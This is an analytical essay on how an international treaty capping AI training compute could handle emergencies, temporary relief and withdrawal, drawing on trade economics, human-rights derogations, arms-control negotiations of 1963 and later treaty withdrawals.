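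A government that cannot foresee the next decade's crises will sign a treaty more readily, and promise more, if it knows that it can get relief. But an escape clause also makes it easier for a government to abandon a promise it merely regrets, and the other parties may then hesitate to rely on the treaty. Drafters can forbid exit, allow withdrawal, offer temporary relief that keeps the state inside the treaty, or combine these options.

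### Putting a price on escape

Trade economists and political scientists have studied this choice most closely. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled two governments that have agreed to keep their tariffs low. Each year a shock, such as a surge of cheap imports, changes how hard domestic firms press for protection. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but cannot see how much the other faces or predict its own future pressure. The more pressure a government faces, the more it gains by breaking the agreement for a year.

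Without an escape clause, the two governments hold each other to the agreement by threatening to end it. A severe enough shock can therefore end the agreement, even if both would have liked to return to low tariffs a year later. An escape clause lets a government raise its tariffs temporarily, accept a penalty that both sides fixed in advance, and then return to the agreement. The other side tolerates this because it may need the same relief later. Nobody has to force the government to accept the penalty, because refusing would end the agreement. The trade institution only has to check that the government has complied and tell the others.

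Suppose a government would gain 2 by breaking the agreement in an ordinary year, lose 10 by keeping it in a real emergency, and lose 5 by using the escape clause in either case. In the ordinary year, escaping would leave the government worse off by 3, so it complies. In the emergency, it escapes and loses 5 instead of 10.

The price of escape can be too low or too high. At a price of 1, the government would escape in ordinary years as well, and tariffs would rarely stay low. The upper limit depends on how much the government values the agreement's future. If it values that future at 8 and the price is 9, a government in an emergency would do better to break the agreement for good and lose only 8. In this example, any price between 2 and 8 works. Without an escape clause, the government would leave in an emergency, because it would gain 10 and lose only 8.

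Rosendorff and Milner express the problem in terms of patience. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's, G the yearly gain from cooperation over a tariff war, and B the largest gain it could make by cheating. Without an escape clause, cooperation survives only if δ is greater than B / (G + B). If G is 1 and B is 10, δ must exceed 0.91. A government with a δ of 0.89 is below that threshold, but it values the agreement's future at δG / (1 − δ), or about 8 (ignoring the benefits lost in escape years), so it would accept a loss of 5 to stay.

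Trade law gives governments a choice of ways to escape their commitments. A government that uses the ordinary safeguard clause owes compensation, but it owes none if it imposes antidumping duties, which it justifies by alleging that foreign firms are selling at unfairly low prices. Governments used the antidumping route more than two thousand times between 1970 and 2001. If an AI treaty had a strict emergency clause and a loose exception for defence research, governments would likewise use the exception instead of the emergency clause.

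### When the gain is permanent

The penalty for using the escape clause works in the trade example because escape is worth more to a government in an emergency than under ordinary temptation, and because the government wants the agreement to continue afterwards. Both conditions may be absent in a breakout, a rapid move from compliance to prohibited AI development.

Suppose a government believes that one large training run would give it a decisive and irreversible lead, which it values at 1,000. Another government, whose hospitals are under cyberattack, would gain only 10 from exceeding the cap. A price of 5 for using the escape clause would stop neither, and any price high enough to stop the first would also stop the second. A price works in trade because the government in real trouble is willing to pay the most, which distinguishes it from the others. Here the government with only a pretext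 would pay the most, so charging a price would favor it over the government with a real emergency.

The threat of retaliation also becomes a weaker reason to offer compensation. A government compensates its trading partners because it wants them to keep cooperating. If it expects to dominate them, it has little reason to preserve the agreement, and they may never get the chance to retaliate.

Drafters could instead reduce the value of an escape. If the emergency run is no larger than the danger requires, inspectors stay at the site, and the parties jointly control the finished model, then exceeding the cap might again be worth 10 to a government in need and only 2 to a government looking for an advantage. A price of 5 would then deter the second government but not the first.

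Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a catastrophe would not restrain a government, at least once a race has begun. Tan models two players who compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The winner takes nearly everything, the loser gets almost nothing, and a failure ruins both.

In a much simplified version of the reasoning, the first side to deploy gains 10 if all goes well, but whichever side deploys, there is a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 100. Deploying first is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100, or −23, while waiting as the rival deploys is worth −30. Both results are terrible, but deploying first is better by 7. If each side lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, the figures would be −293 and −300, and the difference would still be 7, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever side deploys.

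Tan's model contains no treaty, so applying it to treaty exit requires extrapolation. A party that trails in AI and expects the leader to break out has a strong reason to do so first, since a hurried attempt offers at least some chance of control. It would probably lose an open race, so its best hope is to start before the leader notices. Giving months of formal notice would forfeit that head start. A trailing state that has decided to race is therefore more likely to cheat in secret, or to leave without warning, than to use a withdrawal clause.

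The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If the treaty reliably stops the rival from deploying, staying is worth 0 in the same example and leaving is still worth −23. A government would leave only if it thought the rival at least 77 per cent likely to deploy despite the treaty. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. The players in that model choose before the race begins, which is closer to the position of states that have just signed a cap.

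Much then depends on how great governments think the danger is. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent would value leaving at 4.5, and would be tempted to leave even if it trusted its rival completely. No withdrawal clause can settle disagreements about the risk, so how a party sees it when it signs may matter more than the exit terms.

One of Tan's remedies is to make the winner share its gain with the loser. If the winner in the example had to give up 40 per cent, the advantage of deploying first would fall from 7 to 1.4. Tan thinks verification would slow the race during development but leave an unstable final stage in which a player might break out, and that sharing would help stabilize that stage. But a state with decisive superiority could refuse to hand over the loser's share. A treaty could reduce this problem by distributing benefits while it is in force,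 such as access to chips and approved models, so that a party that left would lose something it already had.

### Evidence from other treaties

Withdrawal clauses are common, and states leave treaties fairly often. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted about 1,500 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from the roughly 5,400 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations. Many were routine, since states often denounce an old convention when they join its replacement. The total is good evidence that withdrawal is an ordinary legal act, but weak evidence of how states treat an agreement that limits military power.

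Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, considered withdrawal terms as an incentive to join a treaty. They compared notice periods in 86 agreements, about seven in ten of which required more than the four months that Finke recommends for AI. Koremenos (2016) later used a random sample of agreements to study how states design them. Random sampling helps because well-known withdrawals, such as North Korea's from the NPT, are a poor guide to how exit clauses normally work.

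The best evidence that flexibility helps comes from trade. *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt 2008) compared states that had a domestic antidumping law, and so could use that escape, with states that had none. States with a law were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. The result held when the study allowed for the possibility that states pass antidumping laws because they already plan to join.

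Human rights treaties let governments suspend, or "derogate from", some rights in an emergency. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) used worldwide data on derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007, and found that democracies whose leaders had to answer to voters and effective courts were especially likely to derogate. It concluded that a formal derogation gives such leaders time and reassures people at home that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. A government that faces no such scrutiny has less reason to file one. An AI treaty that relied on governments to report their own emergencies might therefore record the conduct of closed states much less reliably than that of open ones.

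All these comparisons are subject to selection bias, because states choose which treaties to join and what exit clauses to include. Suppose nervous neighbours sign ten treaties and secure states sign another ten. Four of the first group and one of the second would lose a member whatever their exit terms. If only the nervous neighbours insist on withdrawal clauses, 40 per cent of the treaties with a clause will lose a member, compared with 10 per cent of those without, even though the clauses caused none of the departures.

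A flexible treaty can also look more successful than it is if easy exit attracts states that never meant to change their behaviour. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* addresses the related puzzle of why states with poor compliance records sometimes join treaties as readily as states with good ones, or more so. Its explanation involves the concessions states make to bring in a rising power, including terms that make leaving easier. A state catching up in AI might well demand such terms.

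Kucik and Reinhardt address selection more directly than a simple count can, but their result concerns tariffs, which a government can lower again. The result supports including some flexibility in an AI treaty to get states to join. It gives much weaker support for a quick exit from a cap, because a model finished during the exit still exists after the state returns to the cap.

### Two models of temporary relief

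Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, allows a government to derogate from its obligations during an officially proclaimed public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government may depart from them only as far as the situation strictly requires. Its measures must respect its other duties under international law and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.

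Some rights remain in force throughout, including the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, and freedom of thought and religion. The government must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has derogated from and why. It must notify them again on the date the derogation ends. It does not need advance permission and pays the other parties no compensation.

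The Covenant combines this relief with a bar on leaving. It has no withdrawal clause, and when North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1997, the UN Secretariat replied that this would require the consent of all the parties. Later that year the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, agreed that a party cannot denounce it, reasoning partly that the rights belong to the people living in the country. That reasoning applies only partly to a training cap, which protects other states as well as a country's own people, but drafters could still combine temporary relief with a bar on withdrawal.

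Trade safeguards put more weight on proof and compensation. Under Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and the 1994 Agreement on Safeguards, a government must first investigate and find that rising imports are causing or threatening serious injury to a domestic industry. It must also notify the other members and consult the exporting countries. It can then restrict the imports for up to four years, or eight with an extension, but it must gradually relax any restriction that lasts more than a year.

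The government must also try to agree on compensation with the exporters, usually by lowering other tariffs. If they cannot agree, the exporters may withdraw concessions of equivalent value, but they must wait three years if the imports have risen in absolute terms and the restriction follows the rules. That delay makes it easier for a government with a well-founded claim to use the escape clause.

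Domestic procedures can filter claims before they reach other governments. In the United States, an industry or a public official can ask the International Trade Commission to investigate under Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974, and the president decides on relief only if the commission finds injury. Rosendorff and Milner report that 92 cases between 1975 and 1990 led to import relief for 13 industries and adjustment assistance for seven more.

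A derogation clause for a training cap could borrow from both models. Article 4 could supply the requirements of strict necessity and immediate notice, along with a set of obligations that no emergency can suspend. Inspectors' access should be among those obligations, because without it the other parties could not tell whether the emergency training run had stopped. The trade rules could supply the requirements of an investigation before relief and a fixed end date.

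Both models have a timing problem. Under Article 4, scrutiny comes after the government has acted, which may be too late when a banned run takes hours. A full trade investigation would take too long for a government whose hospitals are failing. Compensation is also a weaker check than in trade, because lower tariffs on steel would do little to reassure a rival that had fallen behind in AI. Drafters would have to rely more on limits on the size and use of the emergency run.

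### Planning for the end of a cap

Temporary relief deals with one party's emergency. A cap may also become unnecessary for every party, for example because researchers have learned to make advanced AI safe. Finke compares conditions for raising the cap in that case and calls them relaxation conditions. A condition that ends the agreement altogether is a termination condition.

Finke rates each option on four criteria. Accuracy is whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when someone tries to manipulate it. Verifiability is whether the parties can agree that the condition has been met, and sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves them. Precedent is the record of similar terms in earlier treaties. Finke would give accuracy the most weight, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

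| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Low to medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
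| Conditions agreed later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to verify but doesn't show that lifting the cap is safe, and developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend the last year preparing for a race. A condition based on the absence of AI incidents is also a weak test of safety, because the restrictions themselves may be preventing incidents. An opponent of relaxation could also stage an incident to keep the cap in place. If the condition were a joint project that had to include a particular state, that state could keep everyone else under the cap by staying out.

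Progress in preparedness scores best on accuracy, since it would require better safety research and better plans for the social effects of AI. But it is hard to decide how much progress is enough. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them making it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed this within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have raised its cap too early.

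Finke therefore proposes that the parties start with the cap and agree later on the conditions for relaxing it. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not accept its proposals by the end of that period, they could agree to extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke bases this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its parties to research before they agreed on specific cuts, but would impose the restrictions at the outset because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

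The proposal sensibly avoids asking negotiators to define safe AI before anyone knows how. But it also gives every party some power over how the cap ends. If the cap lapses unless all agree to extend it, a government that wants to race can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait, without having to withdraw or claim an emergency. Finke suggests that a smaller group of parties could decide instead, which would help only if the likely holdout did not have a veto in that group. A rule that kept the cap in force until the parties agreed on something better would protect it more reliably, but fewer governments would sign.

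Finke adds a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice, only because a state outside the agreement might have a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Without such a state, Finke would leave out the right, citing disputed withdrawals from arms-control treaties and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

The naval treaty is an odd precedent for having no exit, though, because any party could end it after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan gave that notice in 1934. The treaty better supports a fixed period of commitment followed by slow, predictable exit. It also shows the danger of letting one party's departure end the limits for everyone.

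The risk from outsiders is a good reason for some flexibility, but it may not require withdrawal. If a non-party built a data centre large enough to exceed the cap, the members could raise their own limit together and keep their inspectors. A member that withdrew alone would still face the outsider and would lose the treaty's protection against its other rivals. The option to withdraw would still matter if one member vetoed the increase.

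### Preparing for collapse in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* accepts that an agreement may not last. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published this scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China pause the training of more capable AI, put almost all their chips in data centres that both can inspect, and later jointly raise a ceiling on capabilities. Companies must publish their algorithms. The two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, by which time they hope to have made it safe.

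Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's writing, explains how fear of collapse shaped its timetable. The strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The plan also assumes that each side may hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips, which might be enough to produce dangerous AI after a decade or more. It therefore uses the pause to build better AI for safety research. The alternative, Plan S, is a complete halt, which according to Plan A could plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

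*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a deal that relies on a threat instead of exit terms, an arrangement called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each government's computers are within its rival's reach. If the deal dissolves, China is expected to destroy its machines in Canada before the Americans can seize them, and the United States is expected to do the same with its machines in Mongolia.

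In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, this sets an enormous penalty for leaving and offers no relief at a lower penalty. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, when the two countries disagree about a new training method, their presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until both agree to ban it. A government would want to know the rules for such disputes before it put much of its economy at a rival's mercy.

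A member of the Plan A team replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He argued that even a "relatively structureless" agreement, in which governments handle problems case by case, would improve on the present race. That may be true of transparency alone, but it is less convincing when the agreement includes the threat of destruction, which could turn an ordinary dispute into a crisis.

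Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt that the threat would hold. If one side cheats, the victim can destroy the cheater's data centres and lose its own in return, or leave them intact and race. The cheater may already have copied its models elsewhere, so destroying its data centres might not restore the balance. To prevent a quick recovery, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. A government that hesitated for a few days might act too late.

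Forethought also argues that the plan makes a collapse more dangerous the later it comes, because computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. An improvement that would have taken a year without the plan could take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. Each government would know that the other could advance this quickly, and the one that trusted its rival less would be tempted to move first. Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly, though it concedes that software advances are harder to keep from secret projects.

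Friedman makes a similar point in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, calling the data centres economic hostages that either side might attack or seize during a false alarm. He reports that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. With a risk that high, the exit terms deserve as much attention as the inspections.

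He would start with narrow obligations, concessions that each side can reverse, outside help in settling disputes, and withdrawal periods. Reversible concessions would limit what a departing state could take with it, which a notice period alone cannot do. But they would also mean the agreement achieves less at first, and a leading state might prefer to keep its advantage. Still, a government with a real emergency could ask for relief and remain a member, whereas under Plan A it would have to persuade its rival by telephone.

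## Wording the ground for withdrawal

The supreme-interests clause lets a party leave a treaty when it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It dates from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Many arms-control treaties have used it since. The United States had wanted a narrower ground for withdrawal, and its reasons apply equally well to a cap on AI training.

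### The Moscow negotiations of 1963

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, at first wanted no withdrawal clause. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, told him that the Senate might not approve a treaty without one. According to the US State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, argued that a clause would restrict withdrawal, since every contract has limits, stated or implied. Both sides had already voiced reservations about countries that might test outside the treaty, the Soviets about France and the Americans about China.

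Harriman and Fisher's *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18* reproduces an American draft with two grounds for withdrawal. A party could reconsider its position if it determined that another party had broken the treaty, or that any other state had done what the treaty forbade its parties to do. It would have to consult the other parties and give at least 60 days' notice. The notice would count only if it came between 60 and 120 days after the event, so that no government could withdraw because of an explosion that happened long ago.

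Gromyko objected that any mention of violations accused someone. His own draft allowed withdrawal in "extraordinary circumstances". George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned President Kennedy that senators would conclude from such a clause that the commitment meant nothing. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* records that Ball also said the Soviet Union had given much the same justification for resuming nuclear tests in 1961.

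On 19 July Harriman proposed replacing the Soviet phrase with "any nuclear explosion has occurred in prohibited environments", and hinted that the talks could fail over the issue. Hailsham asked whether the Soviets would reject any reference to a nuclear event, even one that implied no violation. "Yes, indeed!" Gromyko replied, according to the US State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*. He said everyone would understand the broader words to refer to nuclear explosions, but would not write this into the treaty.

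Washington told Harriman to hold firm. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* called the Soviet version "totally illusory" because a party could cancel for any reason on 90 days' notice. By 22 July the Soviet draft tied the circumstances to the treaty's "contents", and Harriman suggested settling the rest through translation. According to the US State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*, the English text would say "subject matter" instead of "contents" and "extraordinary events" instead of "extraordinary circumstances", while the Russian text stayed as it was.

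The Americans gained from the link to the treaty's subject, but probably gained less from the change from "circumstances" to "events". An event suggests something that happened on a particular date, whereas circumstances can include a slow trend. But the English and Russian texts are equally authentic, so a party could still rely on the broader Russian word. The Americans also had their own reasons to want an easy exit. In the US State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), John McCone, the director of the CIA, accepted a clause tied to the treaty's content with 60 to 90 days' notice, and said he preferred a shorter period to a longer one.

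### What the clause requires

Article IV of the test ban, in the text published by FCDO (1964), allows a party to withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter ...", have jeopardised its supreme interests. The words "it decides" give the judgement to the party that wants to leave. The clause leaves open whether anyone else may review that judgement.

The treaty does not define "extraordinary", but the word suggests that a party cannot rely on the ordinary disadvantages of compliance, such as falling behind in a technology that it agreed to restrict. The requirement that events relate to the treaty's subject matter excludes grievances about trade or borders. It does little to exclude military grievances, because almost any threat from a nuclear rival relates to nuclear weapons in some way. Article IV also requires a withdrawing party to give the other parties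 three months' notice, but it does not require the party to give reasons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 kept the test ban's ground for withdrawal and added to the procedure. Under Article X, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a party must also notify the UN Security Council and include a statement of the extraordinary events "it regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests". The notice period is again three months, not six as Finke gives it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, used the same ground and also required a party to state its reasons, but with six months' notice. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve months' notice.

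The If Anyone Builds It version of the AI treaty copies the withdrawal ground in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty almost word for word. Under Article XV, a withdrawing party must give the treaty's own agency twelve months' notice and cooperate with it during that time. The party does not have to state its reasons, so the draft is weaker than the NPT on this point.

### Six departures

The table compares six announcements of withdrawal, one of which covers five countries. Two of the treaties require no particular ground for withdrawal. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, allowed withdrawal on notice alone. The Mine Ban Treaty lets a party leave for any reason but requires a full explanation.

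| Departure | Main reason given | Notice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, NPT, 1993 | American nuclear threats and biased inspectors | Three months, halted a day before the end | Three governments questioned the reasons |
| North Korea, NPT, 2003 | American hostility and inspectors' demands | None; North Korea relied on its notice of 1993 | Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal |
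| United States, ABM Treaty, 2001–02 | Missiles from terrorists and rogue states | Six months | Russia called it a mistake |
| United States, INF Treaty, 2019 | Russian non-compliance | Six months, with American duties suspended from the start | Russia suspended its own duties |
| United States, Open Skies, 2020 | Russian non-compliance | Six months | European allies expressed regret; Russia left in 2021 |
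| Five European states, Mine Ban Treaty, 2025 | The military threat from Russia | Six months | Campaigners accused them of playing politics |

In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the treaty's depositaries, Russia, Britain and the United States, questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. Their statement was circulated in *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General* (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993). They recalled that they had given North Korea nuclear security assurances, and insisted that its duties remained in force.

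The three governments' point about subject matter is debatable, since a nuclear threat plainly concerns a treaty about nuclear weapons. Their reference to assurances is a better answer because it disputes the threat itself. They did not declare the notice void, but they and others had three months to act. American and North Korean diplomats met, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

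In January 2003 North Korea used that suspension to avoid giving new notice. KCNA's *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003) declared an "automatic and immediate" withdrawal, treating the 1993 decision as paused. It cited North Korea's inclusion in President George W. Bush's "axis of evil", the end of American oil deliveries, and resolutions by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Article X does not provide for pausing a notice. If a state could suspend its notice a day before it took effect and resume it ten years later, the other parties would lose the time that notice is meant to give them.

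North Korea also declared that it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons, but it tested one in 2006. A duty to state reasons leaves a record that others can check against later conduct, though it does not guarantee that the reasons are true.

President Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. In his public statement, which Finke distinguishes from the formal notice to Russia, he said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and rogue states. But the treaty's purpose was to hinder missile defence. The spread of missiles to more countries was a better reason, though it was a long-running trend rather than an event. A list like the one Harriman had offered in 1963 would have given Bush no ground for withdrawal, because he did not accuse Russia of a breach and a rogue state that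 built offensive missiles was not doing what the treaty forbade.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) withdrawal would have passed that test more easily, since the United States alleged a breach by the other party. The time limit would have been harder to meet, because the United States had publicly accused Russia of the violation since 2014. With a window of 60 to 120 days, it would have had to withdraw years earlier or show that a continuing breach kept the window open. The limit would have stopped a government from using an old grievance as a pretext, but it would also have penalized a government for spending years trying to bring its partner back into compliance.

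Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice within two months of each other in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the treaty banning landmines. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. According to the Lieber Institute, the director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called these decisions, along with Ukraine's, "political games". The Mines Advisory Group, a demining charity, was more sympathetic to the Baltic states but warned that leaving would help governments that ignore international law.

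These withdrawals suggest that states can leave a treaty in an orderly way, and give reasons that outsiders can assess, even when the treaty does not require a substantive ground. They also show that departures can spread. Zavorotko and Plotnikov, writing for the Lieber Institute, call them "arguably the last straw" before Ukraine suspended the treaty.

### Whether the ground or the procedure had more effect

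In these cases, procedural duties appear to have constrained governments that had already decided to leave more than the substantive ground did. None of them stayed because it could not find an extraordinary event, and states left treaties that required a ground in much the same way as they left treaties that did not. Only North Korea, in 2003, refused to wait for the notice period to run.

Notice also seems to have affected what governments did. The United States began building silos for missile interceptors in Alaska two days after the ABM Treaty ended. Sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a range that treaty had banned. It had suspended its INF obligations six months before the treaty ended, so by its own reasoning it could have tested the missile during those months. It may have waited for the treaty to end, or the missile may not have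 been ready.

However, a list of departures cannot include governments that the ground deterred from leaving. Some officials may have considered leaving the NPT and found no respectable reason to give. In 2026 Finke still counted North Korea as the only state to have used Article X. Iran came under pressure to withdraw too in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. Its parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the inspectors, but Iran did not give notice of withdrawal that year. The wording of Article X may have had little to do with this, since Iran had diplomatic reasons to remain a party. Iran's choice also shows that a government can reduce its obligations in practice without meeting any test for leaving.

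Governments also lost little by waiting out the notice period in most of these cases. Six months matters little to a government that needs years to build a missile defence, but much more to one that could finish a banned training run within hours. Governments would therefore probably be less likely to observe a notice period under an AI treaty than the record suggests.

A sceptic would object that great powers leave treaties when they wish, whatever a clause requires. Gromyko made a similar point in 1963, when he told Harriman that nobody could restrict a state's right to withdraw. In its guidance to Harriman, the State Department accepted that a state always has the power to leave a treaty when its supreme interests are in jeopardy, but distinguished this power from a right under the treaty. It thought that treaties in general would lose dignity if states left without such a right, even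 for reasons that everyone accepted.

The objection is correct about the final outcome. No court stopped the United States from leaving three treaties in two decades, and the immediate diplomatic damage was modest. But delaying a withdrawal can be useful even when nobody can prevent it. In 1993 the notice period gave diplomats time to change North Korea's decision, at least for a decade. The other parties can also respond to a stated reason, as the depositaries did with their security assurances. If a state says it is leaving an AI treaty because of a rival's secret data centre, the rival can offer to open the site, but it would not know what to offer if the state gave no reason.

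### A general formula, a closed list, or both

An AI treaty could keep the supreme-interests clause, which would cover every real emergency, including unforeseen ones, but also nearly every pretext. A government that wanted to race could cite a rival's investment plans, the decline of its own AI industry, or a secret intelligence report, and the other parties could object only that they would have judged the matter differently.

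A closed list would give them facts to check. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it might contain these events:

- another party has trained a model above the cap;
- another party has shut inspectors out of a declared data centre for more than a set number of days;
- a state outside the treaty has trained a model above the cap, or has a working data centre that could do so within a set number of weeks.

Under a list of specific events, a rival's investment plans or a decline in the government's own industry would no longer justify withdrawal, but a false intelligence report still might. The American draft of 1963 let a party leave when it "determines" that a listed event has happened, so a government willing to invent evidence could have used the list as easily as the general formula. A list therefore loses much of its value unless the treaty also requires proof.

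A list can also create pretexts. If a laboratory miscounts and trains a model with 2 per cent more computation than the cap allows, the extra capability would be negligible, but every other party would have a listed ground for leaving. The American draft of the test ban had the same weakness, because an underground explosion that leaked radioactive debris across a border would have counted as a breach. Drafters could set the trigger well above the cap, perhaps at twice the limit, and deal with smaller excesses through inspections and penalties.

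The more serious problem with a closed list is that it leaves out events that could remove the reason for staying. A sudden advance in training methods might leave the cap restraining nobody, or criminals might steal a powerful model and release it, and neither event is on the list. The hospital cyberattack is also missing, but sensibly so, because a government in that position needs temporary relief and has no reason to leave for good.

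The best choice is probably a list of events with a residual ground for others. It could cover an event that is as grave as those listed, concerns the training or use of frontier AI, and was not among the risks the treaty already addresses. The withdrawing government would have to explain why neither temporary relief nor a change in the cap would be enough.

A government could use the residual ground to get around the thresholds in the list. If a rival has shut out inspectors for ten days and the list requires thirty, the government could call the shorter exclusion an event of equal gravity. The treaty should therefore provide that an event of a listed type cannot qualify under the residual ground if it falls short of its threshold. This would exclude some sincere claims. A government with excellent evidence that an outsider's data centre was three-quarters finished would have to wait, or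 ask the other parties to act with it. The clause would still block more pretexts than the general formula and exclude fewer emergencies than a closed list.

Drafters would also have to decide whether one party's withdrawal should entitle the others to leave. The landmine cases suggest caution, because governments watch their neighbours, and a single notice could prompt the other parties to leave before anyone had built a data centre capable of a banned run. But the remaining parties should not have to observe the cap while a former member races to exceed it. A state that had withdrawn would be outside the treaty, so the third event on the list would entitle the others to leave once that state had such a data centre, but not on its notice alone.

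### A rival's lawful progress

One member's progress within the rules should not normally be a ground for another to withdraw. Suppose a member develops better AI for drug design, which the treaty permits, and earns a fortune from it. A competitor may regret having signed, but the parties agreed to allow such work. If such success justified withdrawal, any member that fell behind would have an excuse to leave, and the leader would have an incentive to hide its results.

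There is a case for an exception when lawful work produces the danger that the treaty was meant to prevent. A member that found a way to build a dangerous system with less computation than the cap allows might threaten everyone without breaking the treaty. Here too, the other members should first try to lower the cap. If the member that made the discovery vetoed this, the others would have a strong claim to withdraw under the residual ground, because the treaty would then protect that member's advantage rather than limit a common risk.

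Progress by an outsider is different, because the outsider never accepted the cap and the members cannot demand that it comply. On 22 July 1963 Gromyko warned that the Soviet Union would want to re-examine the situation if France stayed out and continued testing. Washington instructed Harriman to answer any formal statement on France with a similar one about China, which was trying to acquire the bomb, as the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy* notes. Both superpowers thought French or Chinese tests might matter to them, even though neither country would have been breaking a treaty it had joined.

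A written clause could set the trigger earlier than Article 62 does. In the case Finke treats as typical, an outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build the facilities. A right to withdraw at that stage would give the members time to respond, but a buyer of chips may want them for ordinary commercial services. It seems better to wait until a data centre is working, because satellites and power records can help confirm that, and the members could use the construction period to negotiate with the outsider first.

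The history of the test ban suggests that such an event need not end a treaty. China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964, and France went on testing there until 1974. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union withdrew, although each had foreseen one of these events and reserved its position on it. They could stay in at little risk because they had far larger arsenals than either newcomer and could continue to test underground. Staying in an AI treaty would be riskier, since an outsider that trained a model well above the cap might overtake all the members at once.

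## Deciding who judges an emergency claim

A careful list of grounds does little good if the government relying on it also makes the final decision on whether a listed event has happened. A self-judging clause lets the invoking state decide conclusively whether some or all of the clause's conditions are met. Under full review, a court or council examines the evidence and reaches its own conclusion. Good-faith review lies between the two: reviewers accept the state's judgement unless it seems dishonest or has no plausible connection with the danger.

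Small changes in a clause's wording can greatly change how much a tribunal can review. If a treaty lets the government whose hospitals are under cyberattack exceed the training cap by "measures necessary to stop an attack on essential services", a tribunal can decide both whether there was an attack and whether the training run was necessary. If the treaty allows "measures it considers necessary", the tribunal still decides whether there was an attack, but must largely accept the government's view that it needed the run. If a party may exceed the cap "whenever it considers that its security so requires", the tribunal has almost nothing to check. The supreme-interests clause is close to this last version because it applies "if it decides".

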